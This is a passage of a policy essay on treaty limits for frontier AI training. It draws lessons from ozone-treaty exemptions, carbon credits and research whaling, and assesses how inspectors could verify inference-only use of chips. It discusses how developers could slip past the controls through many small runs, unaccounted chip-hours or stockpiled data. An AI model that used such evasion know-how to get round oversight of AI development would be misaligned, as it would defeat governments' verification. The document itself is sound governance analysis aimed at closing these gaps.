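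An immediate standstill leaves companies less time to react. On December 28, 2021, China announced that it would freeze new capacity for five common HFCs from January 1, two years before the treaty required it, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. Companies had four days' notice, but they had known about the baseline for five years and had already built many of their plants. India, by contrast, will keep granting environmental clearances for new HFC production until the end of 2027, according to The Indian Express' *No new clearances for HFC production in India after 2027*.

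A standstill on AI chip deliveries would cost Nvidia more than $8 billion in sales a week. If negotiations failed, Nvidia would have lost that money for nothing. Governments could instead let deliveries continue but declare that chips delivered from that day on will give their owners no rights. Buyers would then bear the risk, and many would probably wait. The declaration would work only if buyers believed governments wouldn't later give in to owners of the new chips.

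Auctioning the rights also removes the reward for building early, since owning a chip gives no claim to a free right. But existing owners would have to pay to keep using their chips, so the government would lose much of the support it hoped to gain by sparing them.

Shrinking allowances make each right less valuable. The American HFC program cut allowances to 90 percent of the baseline in 2022 and 60 percent in 2024 (EPA 2026), so a company lost a third of its initial allowance within two years. Faster cuts discourage a rush more, but they also take more from owners who never rushed, and lenders will want higher interest on loans for chips whose permission to run may soon expire.

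A government could also limit how companies use chips without limiting how many they own. If companies may use any chip to serve customers but none to train a frontier model, buying chips before the cutoff date gives them no special right. Nvidia and the cloud companies would object less, because they could keep growing. But inspectors would have more chips to watch each year, and developers would still want to finish one last training run before the ban.

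## Whether exemptions defeat the limits

Some users will ask to keep doing what a limit forbids after its cutoff date. A hospital network may want to train a large diagnostic model, or an army may refuse to let inspectors into its data centers. Exempting them wins support and costs the government no money, but an exemption can grow until it matters more than the limit. Exemptions for the same chemical under the Montreal Protocol have had both outcomes.

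### Methyl bromide on farms

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pumped into soil before planting to kill insects, fungi and weeds. It also destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. After that, a country could ask the other members for an exemption for a "critical use," such as growing strawberries.

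*Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), from the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, sets out the conditions for an exemption. The government had to find that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and that users had no feasible alternative. It also had to show that users were keeping emissions low, that existing stocks couldn't meet the need, and that research on alternatives was under way. American users applied every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to its *Critical Use Exemption Information*, and the US government then took its request to the other members. An expert committee recommended an amount, and the members decided.

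| Year | Tons approved | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | United States 9,553; EU 4,393; Israel 1,089 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | United States 5,356; Israel 861; Japan 444 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | United States 2,055; Japan 240; Australia 29 |
| 2014 | 484 | United States 442; Australia 31; Canada 10 |
| 2016 | 658 | United States 235; Argentina 129; China 100 |
| 2019 | 117 | Argentina 41; South Africa 41; Australia 29 |
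| 2022 | 44 | Australia 29; Argentina 10; Canada 5 |
| 2025 | 3 | Canada 3 |

The total for 2016 is higher than for 2014 because developing countries had reached their own deadline and started applying.

Rich countries had cut their exempt use of methyl bromide by 97 percent by 2014, although the exemptions looked like a serious loophole at first. Down To Earth (2004) reported that these countries had won the exemptions by arguing that methyl bromide had no economically viable substitute. The exempt amount for 2005 was almost 30 percent of what they had used in 1991.

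The expert committee's refusals explain only a small part of the decline. From 2005 to 2014, rich countries asked for about 69,200 tons and got about 59,400, or 14 percent less. Most of the decline came from countries asking for less each year as farmers switched to other fumigants, steam, grafted plants or growing without soil. The committee probably encouraged this by publishing the largest dose it would accept for each kind of use. For example, a grower could cut the dose from 26.8 to 10 grams of methyl bromide per square meter by using half as much of a weaker mixture under a tighter plastic film. The committee could reduce a country's request if it assumed a wasteful method.

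The condition about stocks was much weaker. American companies held 12,994 tons in 2004, more than the whole US exemption for 2005, yet the country produced or imported another 7,613 tons for critical uses that year. The panel points out that stocks are private property and their owners may not want to sell. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the new production, but in 2006 a US appeals court ruled that decisions by the treaty's members weren't law that American courts could enforce. An AI agreement that left the conditions for exemptions to later decisions could run into the same problem, so governments would need to write those conditions into domestic law.

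The last exemption went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. It received 5.261 tons of methyl bromide every year from 2011 to 2020, because the province worried that chloropicrin, the main substitute, would pollute the groundwater. But the mixture the nursery already used was one-third chloropicrin, and annual tests since 2015 had found none in the water. The nursery is now moving its plants indoors, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to ask for any methyl bromide for 2026. Yearly review kept this exemption small but couldn't end it while the province banned the alternatives.

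Only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks. TEAP thinks other countries may hold around 1,000 tons, about 350 times Canada's final exemption, and some users may be using those stocks instead of applying for exemptions.

### Methyl bromide at the border

Exporters and port authorities also use methyl bromide on logs, grain and fruit to stop pests from traveling with them. The treaty has exempted these quarantine and pre-shipment uses since 1992 because its members thought there were no alternatives for so many treatments, according to UNEP's *Methyl bromide*. The exemption has no cap and no expiry date. A 1999 amendment required members to report these uses, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes. The members later asked for more detailed data, but made providing it voluntary (Ozone Secretariat).

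Quarantine use of methyl bromide has stayed at around 10,000 tons a year for more than 20 years, and 17 countries account for about 94 percent of it, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2024). In 2005 the critical-use exemption allowed farms to use 60 percent more methyl bromide than was used for quarantine. By 2024 quarantine use was about 2,600 times the amount allowed under that exemption.

There are arguments for letting people use methyl bromide for quarantine. The North American Plant Protection Organization points out that world trade in farm products has grown, so users may now need less of the gas per shipment. A single escaped beetle can also destroy a forest. But the EU stopped using methyl bromide for quarantine in 2010, so at least some importers can manage without it. Elsewhere, users don't have to show the Montreal Protocol's members that heat or another gas wouldn't work,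 and an international standard for wooden pallets, adopted in 2002, lists methyl bromide as an approved treatment.

### Asthma inhalers

Rich countries banned CFC production from 1996 but exempted "essential" uses, those that were necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no feasible alternative. Nearly all the exempt CFCs went into asthma inhalers, roughly 8,000 tons a year in the late 1990s. Countries had to apply for exemptions, and the expert panel reviewed the requests as it did for methyl bromide. In 2000 the members decided that new brands of CFC inhaler would generally not qualify.

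Drug companies developed inhalers that used HFCs, and governments withdrew the exemption for each medicine once patients had enough substitutes. The last exemptions expired in the mid-2010s. Companies with patents on the new inhalers had good reason to want the old ones off the market. But the change cost patients money. For insured Americans, the average out-of-pocket cost of a prescription for the most common asthma drug rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after CFC versions disappeared at the end of 2008.

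### Raw materials and illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol doesn't count a chemical as produced if a factory uses it up in making something else. No one has to apply for this feedstock exemption, and it has no cap. Feedstock use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2019, mainly to make plastics and newer refrigerants. The reaction consumes most of the chemical, but a few percent leaks.

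This exemption does not seem to be the reason for the renewed Chinese production of CFC-11, whose emissions unexpectedly rose after 2012. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to attribute at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam manufacturers in China told investigators from the campaign group EIA that they used CFC-11 because it was cheap.

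No exemption covered that foam, so its production was illegal. The feedstock rule contributed at most indirectly, by letting factories make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, for other purposes. In 2023, Luke Western and colleagues found that emissions of five rarer CFCs had risen until 2020. Three of these are a better example of an exemption allowing emissions, because they can escape from factories that legally make HFCs. Stopping those leaks would require rewriting the exemption, since inspectors and prosecutors can only act against illegal production.

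### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a little HFC-23, a gas that warms the climate thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn 11,700 carbon credits for each ton of HFC-23 they destroyed. Companies in rich countries that bought the credits could emit more than their limits allowed. So if a factory created HFC-23 just to destroy it, the credits raised total emissions.

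Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tons of the refrigerant HCFC-22 a year, plus 3 percent of that amount in HFC-23, a by-product. Destroying those 300 tons of HFC-23 earns 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at €10 each. If the factory ran its equipment better and cut the by-product to 1.5 percent, it would lose half that income. In *Nature* in 2007, Michael Wara calculated that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. Credits up to 2012 would cost about €4.7 billion, while installing equipment to destroy the gas would have cost about €100 million.

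The rules tried to prevent abuse by crediting only older factories, up to their past output, and by assuming at most 3 percent by-product. But Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that some factories seemed to produce more HCFC-22 or more HFC-23 when doing so earned them credits than when it didn't. The EU stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later studied a similar scheme in Russia that lacked effective safeguards, and found that factories had increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for it.

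### Whaling for research

The 1946 whaling convention lets any member give its own citizens permits to kill whales for scientific research, in whatever numbers it thinks fit. The convention's scientific committee can criticize a permit but can't refuse it. Under the convention, whalers should also process the animals as far as practicable, so they can sell the meat.

Japan killed fewer than 1,000 whales for research in the three decades before a ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s. It then killed about 6,700 minke whales in the Antarctic over 18 years. In 2005 it started a larger research program that aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales a year.

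Australia sued, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the program's permits weren't for scientific research. The judges asked whether the program's design was reasonable for its stated aims, and avoided the question of what science is. Japan had hardly considered non-lethal methods and couldn't properly explain its sample sizes. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. Japan began a new program the following year to kill 333 minke whales a year, then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

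### Surplus permits in Europe

The EU's carbon market shows how a limit can fail without a formal exemption. When it opened in 2005, governments gave companies nearly all their emission permits for free, based largely on the companies' own forecasts. In the spring of 2006, the first emissions data showed that companies had received about 4 percent more permits than they needed. The permit price fell by more than half within weeks and was close to zero by the end of 2007.

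Electricity companies still made large profits. If a permit to emit one ton costs €20, a coal plant that emits 0.9 tons per megawatt-hour uses €18 of permits for each megawatt-hour. The company could have sold those permits, even if it got them for free. So companies raised their prices, and researchers estimated that German and Dutch companies passed on 60 to 100 percent of the permits' value to customers.

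A bigger surplus followed when the recession cut emissions and companies used cheap foreign credits, many of them from HFC-23. By the end of 2013 there were about 2 billion spare permits, more than a year's worth. The EU made most power plants buy their permits from 2013 and started withdrawing the surplus in 2019. The surplus delayed the limit's effect but didn't permanently defeat it. By 2023, emissions from the power plants and factories in the market had fallen to almost half their 2005 level.

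### What the shrinking exemptions had in common

| Exemption | Who approves it | When it expires | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide on farms | Treaty members, after expert review | Usually after a year | Fell from 16,050 tons to 3 |
| CFCs in inhalers | Treaty members, after expert review | Usually after a year | Ended |
| Methyl bromide for quarantine | No approval by other members | Never | Stayed near 10,000 tons |
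| Feedstocks | No approval by other members | Never | Grew by three-quarters in ten years |
| HFC-23 credits | A UN board | After 7 or 10 years | Grew until the EU stopped accepting them |
| Research whaling | The whaling country | When that country chooses | Grew until a court stopped the program |

The two exemptions that shrank were limited to named uses and lapsed unless the applicant proved again that it still needed them. Experts who didn't work for the applicant checked the claim. Neither exemption had a fixed cap on the total, but the members approved a smaller amount most years, so a cap seems to have mattered less than expected.

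Both exemptions also had substitutes that kept improving, which may be the main reason they shrank. The inhaler exemption couldn't end until HFC inhalers reached pharmacies, and Canada's exemption stalled for ten years without a permitted alternative. But substitutes weren't enough on their own, because quarantine use stayed level even after Europe had given it up. Six cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed, and quarantine use may simply be harder to replace than soil treatment.

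In the research whaling and HFC-23 cases, the exempt activity also produced something to sell, so users of the exemption had a reason to do more of it than its stated purpose required.

### Narrow and scientific AI models

Small exemptions are more dangerous in an AI agreement than in an ozone agreement. The harm from exempting three tons of methyl bromide is limited by the quantity, but a single exempt training run might produce the system that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

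The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Scher and colleagues would let exempt training runs exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit under supervision, or give them a "presumption of approval" between 10^22 and 10^24. Naming some uses and having a technical body decide are both strengths of the draft. But the head can exempt any other activity they consider safe. The draft sets no expiry date for exemptions, and applicants don't have to show that a smaller model would fail. A presumption of approval puts the burden of proof on the inspectors.

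The American and Chinese vetoes would stop many bad exemptions, but either country could apparently also veto a decision to withdraw one. The United States could then keep an exemption that favored American carmakers for as long as it wanted. If every exemption expired after a year, either country could end one by vetoing its renewal.

A stricter rule could copy the methyl bromide conditions. The obvious substitute for a new medical model is an existing model with some extra training, and the draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP of such training. A company would have to show that it had tried this and that the result wasn't good enough. Experts could also publish standard amounts of computation, like the maximum doses of methyl bromide for strawberries. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per piece of data, a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion pieces of data needs 1.2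 × 10^23 FLOP. A company that asked for 10^24 FLOP to train it would get about an eighth of that unless it could justify the rest.

The exemption for research is looser. The draft permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities." Scientists often can't know beforehand whether it will. For the DNA model Evo 2, researchers developed a new design that trains faster than standard designs on very long sequences, and related designs also work on ordinary text. A method developed for a permitted use can therefore spread beyond it, as a feedstock can.

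### The list of approved methods

The MIRI draft partly addresses such leaks. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on the technical body's approved list, and inspectors would check the code before a run started. A biologist could invent a better method but couldn't use it at scale until that body approved it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the critical-use rules did. An unlisted method in someone's code would also be evidence of forbidden research.

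The draft doesn't specify which methods would be on the list at first or how a developer would get one added. An approved method could be used in every later run, so small gains could compound. If the technical body approved ten methods and each made training 10 percent more efficient, a run of the same size would achieve 2.6 times as much. The body could lower the training limits whenever it added a method, much as the acid rain law scaled down everyone's allowances to offset special favors. Other developers would then have a reason to object to weak applications, because each approval would lower their own limits.

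### Medium-scale training

The rules for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are the closest to the critical-use process, since each run needs approval from both countries' inspectors unless an exemption applies. The technical body can also pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. The draft doesn't limit the number of runs.

Smaller runs, which need no approval, could add up. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about 12,600 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in a year, enough to test many ideas. The draft counts a large-scale search for the best training settings as a single run, which should cover the most obvious way to split a big project. A company could still claim that its experiments were unrelated. Inspectors could limit the total computation each company uses on small runs and ask for a justification above that amount.

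### Safety research

Safety research resembles research whaling, because a company that trains a powerful model to study its dangers also learns how to build powerful models. If regulators offered extra computing power for studying dangerous behavior, a company might also create dangerous models it didn't need, as some factories apparently produced more HFC-23 than they had to.

The MIRI draft would allow exemptions for "safety evaluations," but testing a model mostly means running it. Some tests need extra training, such as checking whether a user could remove a model's safeguards, but the 10^23 FLOP limit allows for that. It is hard to see why a safety evaluation would need a new model above 10^24 FLOP. A reviewer could ask the applicant what the judges asked Japan: whether a less harmful method would work, why the experiment has to be so large, and what earlier experiments found. The reviewer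 would have to be someone other than the applicant's own government.

### Military and intelligence use

Governments will probably want to exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The MIRI draft keeps military and intelligence sites under the training limits but lets the technical body inspect them differently, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that other countries may see special treatment as unfair.

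American law on HFCs handles a similar demand within a national cap. It guarantees the military enough HFCs for critical missions, but the EPA subtracts that amount from the cap, so other users get less. This works because the harm from HFCs grows with each ton emitted. A cap on secret chips would have to be very small to give the same protection, because even 100 hidden H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in under ten months.

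Restricting what the chips can do is more promising. The MIRI draft would let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training a model currently needs much faster connections than running one. Inspectors might be able to check the cables with the machines switched off, without seeing any secret data. An army that only wanted to run existing models could accept this. If it insisted on fast connections and no inspections, its rivals would probably assume that it meant to train new models.

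## Whether inference-only use can be kept apart from AI development

Owners of training clusters can keep earning revenue by switching them to inference, but this limits AI development only if running existing models doesn't help anyone build better ones. That assumption was safer when developers trained a model for months and then ran it for customers. Developers now use inference at several points in building new models.

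### Where inference feeds development

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The attempts themselves are inference. Developers rarely publish how much computing each part takes, but it can be estimated roughly. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. But chips run much less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. If they reach 5 percent of their peak speed when generating and 40 percent when training, the attempts take 73 percent of the chip time. If the developer trains the model on only a quarter of the attempts, that share rises to 91 percent.

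Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes such synthetic data as increasingly important to AI research. Customer traffic could supply a lot of it. Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, which is roughly three times what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Most of that text would probably make poor training material, but a developer could pick out the best of it.

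A finished model can also perform better when it gets more computing for each question. OpenAI showed this with its o1 model in 2024, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. That December, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 percent on a test of visual puzzles, and about 88 percent with 172 times as much computing. Newer models have since passed both scores, but the result shows how much a company can improve a model's performance without further training, and how expensive that can be.

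Models now do some AI research as well. Chan and colleagues divide this work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Only running the experiments has to involve training. The rest is mostly reasoning and writing code, which many paying customers also want from models.

Some of the experiments are small, too. A study by Peter Barnett, cited in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The MIRI draft would let people keep 16 outside monitored sites. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a ban on large training runs would still leave researchers unsure which of their ideas would work at scale.

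### Keeping customer work separate

The AI Futures Project proposes two rules to prevent developers from using customer inference for AI development. Developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data from anyone, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they retain from serving customers. Without the first rule, another company could run a developer's model, grade the results and sell them back to the developer.

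Auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee would check that computing reported as customer service was actually used to serve customers. As Scher points out, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough within one country if the penalties were harsh. Whistleblowers could also be paid, as they are by the American securities regulator, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

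The data rules are most useful when some training is still legal. If a developer has to use all its computing to serve customers, it can't train on a new dataset until the stop ends. The MIRI draft permits some training, so a developer could use better data to get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher suggests that inspectors could limit how much AI-generated data a run uses, which models may produce it, or which subjects it covers. But inspectors don't yet have a reliable way to confirm what data a developer used, and "AI-generated" is getting harder to define as people publish more text that models helped write.

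Even the AI Futures Project's strictest rule, which reserves all computing for customers, doesn't close the two gaps mentioned earlier, stockpiled data and more efficient inference. Stockpiling data is much like rushing a last training run before a cutoff date, and a longer warning would make it worse. One possible remedy, which the group doesn't propose, is to make developers register their datasets and bar them from training on data generated after a date that has already passed.

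If engineers cut the cost of each answer by two-thirds, a company could use three times as much computing per question for the same money. Judging by the o3 results, and assuming each tripling helps equally, this would raise the score by only 2 or 3 percentage points. So more efficient inference looks tolerable while models mostly answer customers' questions. It would matter much more if models could do AI research on their own, because the same chips could then run three times as many AI researchers.

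### When inference itself needs limits

The MIRI draft focuses on training. Scher and colleagues concede that this wouldn't be enough once a model can "substantially automate AI development itself," and that governments would then have to control inference too, through "more invasive measures."

Companies report that they are getting closer to that point. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Alphabet that AI writes half of Google's new code. They also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who says that some of the strongest engineers he has ever met now hand almost all their coding to AI.

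Writing code is only part of research, though. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes outperformed human experts. But most tests of AI research skill cover software engineering, and it is unclear how much the systems that score well on them speed up real research.

Models seem able to do much of the coding in AI research, but there is little evidence yet that they could do all of the research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. If negotiations take two years, governments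 should probably write controls on inference into the agreement from the start.

They could also agree on how to recognize when those controls begin. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how developers divide their computing, how many researchers they employ, and how much of their research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. If a developer's research sped up while its staff shrank, models would probably be doing more of the work. No single measure is reliable, so the agreement would need several.

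The mildest control is the AI Futures Project's proposal to allow only models at least nine months old to be used for AI research. Auditors would have to judge from what a model was doing whether it counted as research, which the group thinks is doable with practice. Progress would continue because older models could still do research.

Under a stricter control, software would scan everything customers send to a model and everything it produces, and flag prohibited research. Companies already screen for other forbidden uses, so adding this one would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the screening covers every chip would be much harder. Partial coverage wouldn't give that government much confidence, because research by AI needs relatively few chips.

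Screening would also flag many ordinary programmers. Suppose customers send 10 million coding requests a day, and one in 10,000 is for prohibited research. Software that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others would flag 950 prohibited requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. If each took five minutes to review, the work would require more than 500 full-time reviewers. Automatic checks could clear many of the flagged requests first, but some customers would still face delays or send their code to a less strict provider.

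The agreement could instead limit which models the chips may run. Inspectors would approve only models that lacked the skills for AI research or reliably refused to do it, but Scher warns that current methods can't establish either with much confidence. A related proposal would allow new models only if code made up no more than 5 percent of their training data and they scored poorly on tests of AI research. Such models could still draft letters and summarize documents, but their owners would lose much of the market for coding assistants.

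### How inspectors could check the chips

Limits on the connections between machines, mentioned earlier for military sites, can hinder training while still allowing inference. During large-scale training, copies of a model on different machines repeatedly exchange the adjustments each has calculated, while copies that serve customers can work separately. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, training needs on the order of 100,000 times as much communication between groups of chips as inference does.

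Their experiment found a similar gap. They connected two machines, each with two AI chips, and measured about one gigabyte a second moving between them during training and 10 kilobytes a second while the model answered questions. Generating images produced bursts of around 700 kilobytes a second, still below their proposed cap of one megabyte a second. Training under that cap would have taken unreasonably long. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an allowance for it. The test used only four chips, with slower connections inside each machine than large clusters have. The gap could also narrow as training methods change.

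A cap on connections also doesn't help inspectors distinguish an answer written for a customer from an attempt made for reinforcement learning, since both are inference. Inspectors need to know what the chips were computing to tell them apart.

Inspectors could ask the owner to declare each job, then pick some at random and rerun them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would help with this. It would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and compute fingerprints of all the data passing through. If anyone later altered the data, it would no longer match its fingerprint. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints. When they picked one to check, the owner would send the original data to a secure facility, where computers would test it without showing it to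 the inspectors.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the records. If a fraction p of the records is false, inspectors who check k records at random will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would give them a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, whether the data center had produced a million records or a trillion.

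Inspectors would also have to check that the recorded uses add up to the cluster's total capacity. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 98 percent of them, the remaining 144,000 are enough for about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is a fifth of the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, but 20 times the size at which a run needs approval. Inspectors would therefore need very complete records, or a second method, such as capped connections, that makes the unexplained hours less useful for training.

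Recomputing a provider's answers is easiest when the model is public. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method for comparing them with answers from a trusted copy of the same model, and includes a small trial on companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. For a secret model, both governments would need a facility they trusted not to leak it. Cryptographic proofs could avoid the need for such a facility by confirming an answer without revealing the model, but for large models they take minutes per query and much more computing, according to *TensorCommitments* (2026).

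*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements. The table shows how many of the eight include each method, and how ready that method is according to the surveys and prototypes.

| Method | Proposals that include it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 | Can start as soon as governments grant access |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 | Can start with site access |
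| Limits on connections | 5 | Small prototype; needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | 4 | Fingerprinting device is a design; a small team might build a demonstration in a few months |
| Monitoring built into the chip | 4 | Needs further research and better protection against tampering |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 | Spot checks work for public models; secret ones need a shared secure facility |

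The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, listing the split of computing between training and inference among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future." A year later, Scher still thought that checking how chips are used needed significant research. Both could be right, since a company whose staff could go to prison for lying is easier to check than a government that controls the building where the chips are. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be enough within the United States but wants equipment such as network monitors for an agreement with China.

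Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology, since inspectors can count chips and examine cables before any monitoring device is ready. If doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the owner switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off, which is reliable but means the owner earns nothing from them.

### What tighter rules would cost owners

An inference-only rule can protect data center owners' revenue and still limit AI development as long as the permitted models need people to direct their AI research, and inspectors cover nearly all large clusters and can track how the outputs are used. If models learn to do this research themselves, governments will have to restrict some of the inference that owners were counting on for income.

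The one-gigawatt site described earlier costs $50 billion to build and earns about $24 billion a year. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo estimates verification hardware would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The other assumptions in the table are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Assumption | Cost to the site's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Install monitoring hardware | 0.1 to 1 percent of construction cost | $50 million to $500 million once |
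| Rerun samples of declared work | 1 percent of chips set aside | $240 million a year |
| Screen all customer requests | 5 percent of business lost | $1.2 billion a year |
| Run only approved, weaker models | Rents fall 25 percent | $6 billion a year |
| Switch off until inspectors are ready | Six months without income | $12 billion once |

The first two costs are small enough that owners could probably absorb them. Limiting the models would hurt developers first, since their best products might become illegal to run, and then cloud companies, whose customers would rent fewer chips. An owner who accepted an inference-only rule in place of compensation would have good reason to ask what happens if governments later tighten it. Governments could promise to share the loss from any restriction on inference, but that promise would cost more as the models became more capable.

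Even at the high estimate, the monitoring hardware costs about as much as the site earns in eight days. Kokotajlo's figure could be far too low, because companies haven't yet installed this equipment at this scale, but even at ten times that figure the equipment would cost less than half as much as a six-month shutdown. Owners who think a limit is likely could save a lot of money by helping to develop and test the equipment now.
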